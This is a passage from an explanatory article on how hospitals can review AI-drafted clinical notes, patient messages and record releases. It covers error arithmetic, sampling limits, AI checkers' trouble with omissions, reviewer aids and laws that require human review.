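Software that hid every sensitive-looking note from parents would break the Texas law whenever no restriction applied, and would substitute a program's prediction for the professional judgment that HIPAA requires. Releasing everything and reviewing it later would leave the girl unprotected, so the review has to happen before the doctor signs. A useful program would flag that the draft reports violence by someone with access to the record, and prompt the doctor to decide whether to restrict the note. This only works if she reads her drafts, because a doctor who signs fifty of them in ten minutes will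 probably click past the warning too.

### How often records go to the wrong person

No independent study appears to have measured how often hospitals send out the wrong pages, with or without AI. Hospitals have to report breaches to HHS, but those reports cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, and they don't show how many requests the hospitals answered correctly. Wrongful refusals are even less likely to be recorded, since many patients give up.

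Chakravarti writes that software from the vendor Verisma helped to prevent the "potential mis-release of ~200,000 records" over 18 months. These records came from one health system, where a new laboratory connection had been mixing different patients' results. Finding that fault was useful, and a person checking one file at a time might not have seen the pattern. But the figure reflects the size of the fault and isn't a detection rate, because it doesn't include the errors that the software missed. Most of the records might also never have gone to anyone.

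Chakravarti also promises human approval before disclosure, while saying that confidence thresholds trigger human review. If a person approves every release, the threshold presumably determines which pages get a closer look. The approver may then see little more than a list of flags, in which case a treatment note the software failed to flag would go out with human approval.

Licata (2025), in *Release of Information*, puts the steps in a different order. One employee prepares the file, another checks it independently, and software then looks for mistakes that both missed. Licata, an executive at HealthMark Group, also offers no error rates. The order is still attractive because people form their own view before seeing the software's results, which should reduce automation bias, but it takes more staff time.

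Rules built into software also go out of date. Licata told records staff in an autumn 2025 article that some requests need a special attestation under a federal rule on reproductive health. But HIPAA Journal reports that a Texas judge had vacated that rule nationwide in June 2025. A program that still required the attestation would refuse valid requests, and a clerk who trusted it would have no reason to question the refusals.

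A hospital could measure its own error rate fairly cheaply. It could create 100 test files, put another patient's lab result in some and a treatment note in others, send them through its usual release process and count how many of the added documents are released. It should also include some unusual but valid requests and count how many it wrongly refuses.

### Messages that AI drafts

Because patients now see many results immediately, they often write to ask what the results mean. AI can draft the reply or an explanation to go with the result. Holding the explanation until a clinician has read it raises fewer legal problems than holding the result.

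California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email and stays on screen throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed."

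In California, a clinic can send a patient an AI-written message that no one has reviewed, provided it tells the patient that AI wrote it. The clinic can leave out this notice only if a provider reads the message first.

The exemption is meant to reward review, but in practice a clinic only has to be able to say that a provider reviewed the message. The law doesn't define "reviewed," set a minimum time or require a record of what the provider did. A clinic that worries the notice will make patients trust it less can have a nurse click "approve" on every draft. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians sent more than a third of the drafts with planted errors without changing a word. If those physicians had read the drafts, the messages would have qualified for the exemption, and the patients would have received the errors without the notice.

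A nominal review of an AI-written message could easily leave a patient worse off than no review. The message hasn't really been checked, and she isn't told that AI wrote it or how to reach a person, as she would be without any review. She may also trust the message more because it comes from her doctor.

There are good reasons for some exemption. If a doctor has rewritten most of a draft, calling it AI-generated would mislead the patient. Patients would also soon ignore notices that appeared on every message. And an exemption gives busy clinics another reason to have someone read the drafts. California could keep these benefits while requiring clinics to record who read each message and for how long. Clinics can also go beyond the law by adding "drafted with AI, reviewed by" and the reviewer's name, which tells the patient how the message was written and gives the reviewer a reason to take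 care.

Suppose Mrs. Pruitt has a blood test for BNP, the heart-strain hormone, and the software drafts this explanation:

> Your BNP is 420, which is higher than last time. This is expected after your recent flare-up of heart failure. No action is needed.

A nurse who checks the number against the laboratory report will find that it is right. The second sentence comes from the uncorrected discharge summary, and it makes a result that needs attention look reassuring. If Mrs. Pruitt had no flare-up, her BNP is rising for some other reason, and the rise may be the first sign that her heart failure is getting worse. The reviewer has to check the stated cause and the advice as well as the number. She should also look for what is missing, such as a question about new swelling or breathlessness.

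### When the patient's own app reads the record

Mrs. Pruitt could also connect an AI app to the hospital's system to fetch her chart, then ask the app what happened to her. No clinician would read the answer before she did.

The new HIPAA rule makes this easier. It defines a "personal health application" as an app that the patient directs and that neither the hospital nor its contractors manage. Pennic reports that transfers to such apps will be free. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is convinced the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the changes and pressed for simpler identity checks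 and for records that AI can use. Valdes founded b.well, a company that connects patients' records to apps, so she has a business interest in both.

A hospital generally can't refuse a patient's request to send her records to an app because it thinks the app will explain them badly. HHS says that patients don't have to give a reason for wanting their records, and refusing because of danger would need a clinician's judgment about that particular patient. The records are hers, and so is the choice to have the app read them.

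She loses some protection, because HIPAA usually stops applying once the information reaches an app that doesn't work for the hospital. That leaves mainly consumer protection law and the app's own promises. The alcohol treatment note can go to the app too, since she is entitled to her own copy. She could send it to a technology company in a few seconds without noticing it was in the file, even though the hospital may have spent days keeping it from a lawyer.

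The app would probably tell her that her heart failure got worse during her stay, because that is written in both the admission note and the discharge summary. If it had the whole chart, it might also compare the phrase "acute on chronic" with four days of steady weights and an unchanged diuretic and point out that they don't fit together, which nobody at the hospital did. Even a plain translation of the phrase could be enough for Mrs. Pruitt to finally understand what was written about her and object.

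HIPAA gives her the right to ask for an amendment. The hospital has 60 days to act, with one extension of 30 days, and it can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. The rule requires a licensed professional for refusals based on danger but not for this decision. Still, only someone with clinical knowledge can sensibly decide whether she had a flare-up. If software rejected her request because two documents agreed, it would repeat the coder's mistake. She should mention the weights and the drug records in her request, and ask for the admitting doctor to review it.

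If the hospital refuses, she can file a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must include the statement or an accurate summary of it whenever it later discloses the disputed entry. If the hospital agrees, it must mark the affected entries and link them to the correction. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell the people she names, and anyone else it knows has the wrong information and might rely on it to her disadvantage. That could include her insurer, her cardiologist and the lawyer. The app has no such duty under HIPAA and may keep describing the flare-up until she has it fetch the record again.

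## Reviewing every output, only the exceptions, or a sample

A hospital can have people review every AI output before anyone uses it, only the outputs that software flags as doubtful, or a random sample afterward. The best choice depends on how many errors each option leaves uncorrected, what the review costs and, for some outputs, what the law allows.

### How many errors each design leaves

Suppose a hospital produces N outputs, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers have a detection rate of d. Then:

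Errors left after review = N × p × (1 − d)

In the UC Davis pilot, an AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and doctors found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. At that rate, about 400 of all the drafts would contain such an error. About 40 of those would remain after review if reviewers caught 90% of the errors, and about 280 if they caught 30%.

These inputs come from different tasks. The 5.3% comes from doctors rating notes of their own visits, while 30% is roughly how often physicians corrected errors planted in AI-drafted messages. The 90% is an optimistic assumption. Its nearest support comes from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, in which an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement and the least experienced one left it in, but one error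 is far too few to establish a rate.

The 5.3% also covers only errors that the UC Davis doctors noticed. If they noticed just 30% of the faulty notes, which is probably too pessimistic, about 1,333 notes would be faulty and about 933 would remain so after review.

The next table compares the designs on the assumption that 400 notes are faulty and that the flagging software picks out half of them, along with 10% of the sound notes.

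| Design | Notes people read | Detection rate in the notes they read | Faulty notes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every note, read carefully | 7,545 | 90% | 40 |
| Every note, read in a hurry | 7,545 | 30% | 280 |
| Only flagged notes, read carefully | About 915 | 90% | 220 |
| Random 5% afterward, read carefully | 377 | 90% | 382 |

Reading every note carefully leaves by far the fewest errors, but at two minutes a note it takes about 250 hours, compared with about 30 for the flagged notes. If the hospital can't provide 250 hours and its doctors rush, reading only the flagged notes could work better. This assumes people read more carefully when they have less to read, which a hospital would have to test.

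A hospital that reviews only flagged notes also needs to sample the others. In this example, 200 of the roughly 6,630 unflagged notes are faulty, or 3%. A random sample of 300 unflagged notes would contain about nine faulty ones, and a careful reader would expect to find about eight of them. If nobody reads the unflagged notes, the hospital learns only about the errors its software caught and will think the software is better than it is.

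### When a check is worth its cost

Reviewing an output is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where L is the average loss from an uncaught error and c is the cost of checking one output.

Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, so a two-minute review costs $5. If the error rate is 5.3% and reviewers catch 30% of errors, review pays when the average uncaught error costs more than about $314. If they catch 90%, the threshold falls to about $105. A potentially serious error in a medical note probably costs more than either figure on average, even though many such errors never hurt anyone.

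Checking every appointment reminder can cost more than it saves. If 1% of reminders are wrong, each mistake costs $10, and a clerk catches 90% of the mistakes, then checking a reminder saves an average of 9 cents. The check costs about 17 cents if it takes the clerk twenty seconds at $30 an hour.

The result also depends on whose losses the hospital counts. The hospital pays for the review, but the patient bears much of the harm from an error, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will review too little. With billing codes, it can even have a financial incentive not to catch errors. At Medicare's rates, Mrs. Pruitt's wrong code would earn the hospital about $3,700 until somebody found it.

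### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. This limit comes from the rule of three, which says that if n random notes contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule works because the chance that all n notes are clean is (1 − p)^n when the true rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

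| Clean notes in the sample | The error rate is probably below | Errors still possible in 100,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Sampling works well for finding common faults. If a new version of the software puts the wrong dose in 10% of notes, a sample of 30 notes has a 96% chance of including at least one with the error.

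Sampling works badly for rare, grave errors. Suppose one note in 10,000 leaves out an allergy and the patient later dies. A sample of 377 notes has less than a 4% chance of including such a note. To show that the rate was probably below one in 10,000, auditors would need 30,000 clean notes, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes each. Even if the hospital valued the loss at only $1 million and reviewers caught 30% of these errors, checking each note would be worth $30, six times its cost. A hospital with an excellent audit result could therefore still be wrong to stop reviewing every note.

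The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor finds only 30% of them, the hospital can conclude from 300 apparently clean notes only that the error rate is probably below 3.3%. A targeted search is better than a random sample for a rare error that the hospital can name in advance. For example, software could compare the allergies in every new note with the patient's existing list and send each mismatch to a person.

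### Why confidence scores miss omissions

A hospital that reviews only exceptions needs a way to choose them. Many products use the model's confidence score, but that score covers only what the model wrote. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's weight loss, the note has no sentence about it to score low, and every remaining sentence may deserve a high score.

A separate AI checker is fast enough to compare every draft with its source. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such checkers, describes one that took 22 seconds to evaluate a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

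AI checkers are fairly good at judging the statements a draft contains. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that splits a hospital summary into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts related to each one. A language model then decides whether the record supports the statement. The researchers compared the system's answers with clinicians' majority judgments on summaries for 100 patients. In the preprint, the best version agreed with the clinicians on 92.7% of the statements in AI-written summaries. Fox and colleagues report that the figure in the later journal article is 93.2%.

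That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported. If 27 of 30 statements are supported, a program that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. The clinicians also disagreed most about the statements that matter most here, those that at least one of the three judged unsupported. On these, they agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time.

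VeriFact treats the existing record as true, so it would probably approve the mention of a heart failure flare-up in Mrs. Pruitt's discharge summary, because the admission note contains the same phrase. Chung and colleagues also state that the system doesn't check for omissions.

The companion study by Fox and colleagues tested whether AI checkers can find omissions. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a sound note with a version containing one planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or changed fact in the other 202. Eight versions of an AI checker scored the notes. They ranked the faulty note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

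Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software optimize the prompt did not make the checkers usable on single notes. Breaking the question into parts helped: the checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to examine, with specific questions such as "Does the note mention weight loss?"

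Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods that worked this way flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete notes. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At those rates, the method would flag about 55 of them and miss the other 95, and it would also flag about 53 complete notes. Results in a hospital could differ, since the cutoffs that worked on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The method also needs a transcript, which some vendors delete.

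Clinicians can instead decide in advance which facts a document must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians named the key facts for each case, and several AI models voted on whether a summary included them. The models scored 81% on a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a panel of seven physicians, compared with 67% for a single expert. Naming facts for every patient would take clinicians' time, but a hospital could write one list for each common condition. For heart failure, the list might include weight, swelling and any change in the diuretic dose. A person would review any note that lacked one of these, however confident the model was.

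### Do AI drafts save work?

Press accounts of a 2026 Dartmouth study contain conflicting claims about whether AI drafts save doctors work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than writing their own, but also that the best method reduced editing by 26%. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* includes both claims in one paragraph.

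*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) supports neither headline. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They set aside about 144,000 for training models and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. No clinician in the study edited a draft for a live patient, and nobody measured time.

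Software compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. It estimated how much of the draft the clinician would delete and how much they would add, and combined the two into one score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26 on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. Only about 20% of that model's text matched the clinician's reply, which may be where the idea of rewriting the "vast majority" came from.

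A clinician might still send a sentence they wouldn't have written themselves. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24, about the same as the best AI draft's. The low scores therefore reflect differences between clinicians as well as faults in the drafts.

The paper's findings about content are more useful to a reviewer. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. In an example from Dartmouth's account, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only corrected the text of the draft would not have asked that question.

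Studies of real use suggest that AI-drafted replies to patients save a little time on average. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that replies went out 6.76% faster with AI drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds a message, but that the effort of reviewing them may cancel out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

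Counting edits also doesn't measure the work of reading. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but reported no significant time savings. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox" because doctors who answer for a report have to check all of it, even if nearly all of it is right. A hospital may therefore not get both full review and large time savings.

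### How to help reviewers catch more errors

If reviewers caught 70% of faulty notes instead of 30%, the number left in the UC Davis example would fall from 280 to 120, without any improvement in the AI. Of the aids considered here, links from each statement to its source have the strongest evidence for improving detection. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), 20 people answered questions about AI summaries of medical notes. When a question concerned something the AI had made up, people with links answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people without them.

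The participants were mostly patients and other members of the public, and the questions directed them to the errors, so clinicians who review whole notes may gain less. The links can also be wrong; experts judged 129 of 159 completely correct. Each link starts from something in the summary, so it won't reveal an omission. But the prototype could also highlight every source passage that the summary covered, and a reviewer could use this to find passages left out, though the study didn't test it.

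After a study of 100 hospital admissions, NYU Langone Health began linking every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original note. In the study, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The article doesn't report whether doctors have caught more errors since the links were added.

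Prompts can direct attention to the parts of a note where mistakes are common or dangerous. Clinicians who edit AI drafts often correct names, drug doses and test details, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. A box that says "Dose correct?" is easy to click without checking, so a better prompt would make the doctor enter the dose before showing the AI's version. For Mrs. Pruitt, a prompt could have asked which of her conditions had become worse. Hospitals would have to limit such prompts to a few fields, or doctors would start clicking past them.

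A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in drafts. If it plants 100 over several months and reviewers correct 62, the detection rate is about 62%, give or take 10 percentage points. Before a note reaches the chart, the system has to remove any planted error the reviewer missed. The test should include omissions, because a reviewer may be good at spotting wrong doses but poor at noticing that an allergy is missing. Reviewers who know that some drafts contain planted errors may also read more carefully.

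Workload limits give reviewers time to check carefully. If a careful check takes two minutes, a reviewer can do at most 30 an hour, and a hospital that assigns 60 will catch fewer errors. Hospitals can use logs to identify reviewers who are going too fast. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) suggest looking for notes that clinicians accept almost unchanged after almost no review time. Both work for Knowtex, a scribe vendor, and they report that clinicians kept 97.99% of its draft text across more than a million signed notes. They acknowledge that acceptance doesn't prove correctness, and they don't report how long the clinicians spent reading.

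Limits on review work can fail if managers use the time AI saves to add more patients. At Stanford, AI wrote overnight summaries for 11 hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, the researchers reported less burnout but only modest time savings, and warned that pressure to see more patients could erase the benefit.

### Should low-risk outputs skip human review?

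The best reason to drop human review of low-risk outputs is that reviewers have limited attention. A nurse who checks hundreds of correct reminders has less time for the drafts that could hurt someone, and seeing so many correct ones may make her less alert. Some review also serves no purpose, such as checking drafted replies to messages that nobody will answer. And approval by reviewers who catch few errors can lead people to trust the outputs more than they should.

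The main objection is that somebody has to decide which outputs are low-risk before anyone reads them. The message about nausea looked routine, but the draft was dangerous because it left out a question it should have asked. A minor error can also become serious when another clinician or program relies on it. If nobody reviews a type of output, the hospital won't notice when a software update makes it worse.

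Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different outputs. A hospital can reasonably stop checking each appointment reminder if software fills in the time and place from the schedule, since the possible mistakes are few and easy to correct. It should still test the template and sample the results. Each free-text reply about symptoms still needs checking, even if the model assigns it high confidence, because the possible mistakes are open-ended and include omissions that AI checkers mostly miss. Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor of the Dartmouth study, doesn't foresee a time when the portal can answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

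### Where the law overrides the arithmetic

The law sometimes requires a person to review every output, even when reviewing only the exceptions or a sample would make more financial sense. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly recommends denial in 0.1% of the cases it marks for denial. If reviewers catch 90% of these errors and each one costs a patient $5,000, the average review saves $4.50, while ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25. But California requires a licensed clinician to decide every denial based on medical necessity, and Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each one individually.

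Other rules also don't allow reviewing only the exceptions or a sample. Under HIPAA, a licensed professional has to judge each refusal to give a patient a record on the grounds that releasing it would be dangerous. Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must review all the records it creates. In Indiana, a provider or billing professional has to review claims before a provider uses AI to submit them, so a hospital can't exempt high-confidence claims. Under Britain's draft guidance, occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement in a decision.

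Hospitals have more freedom with billing codes in most other states and with AI prompts to doctors. For the prompts, the professional standard allows regular audits instead of a check before each one goes out. Federal rules require a signature on every entry in hospital notes, so an audit can't replace the doctor's sign-off there.

None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate. An insurer could have a clinician decide every denial, as California requires, and still miss 70% of the wrong ones. It would need planted errors or an independent audit to find out.
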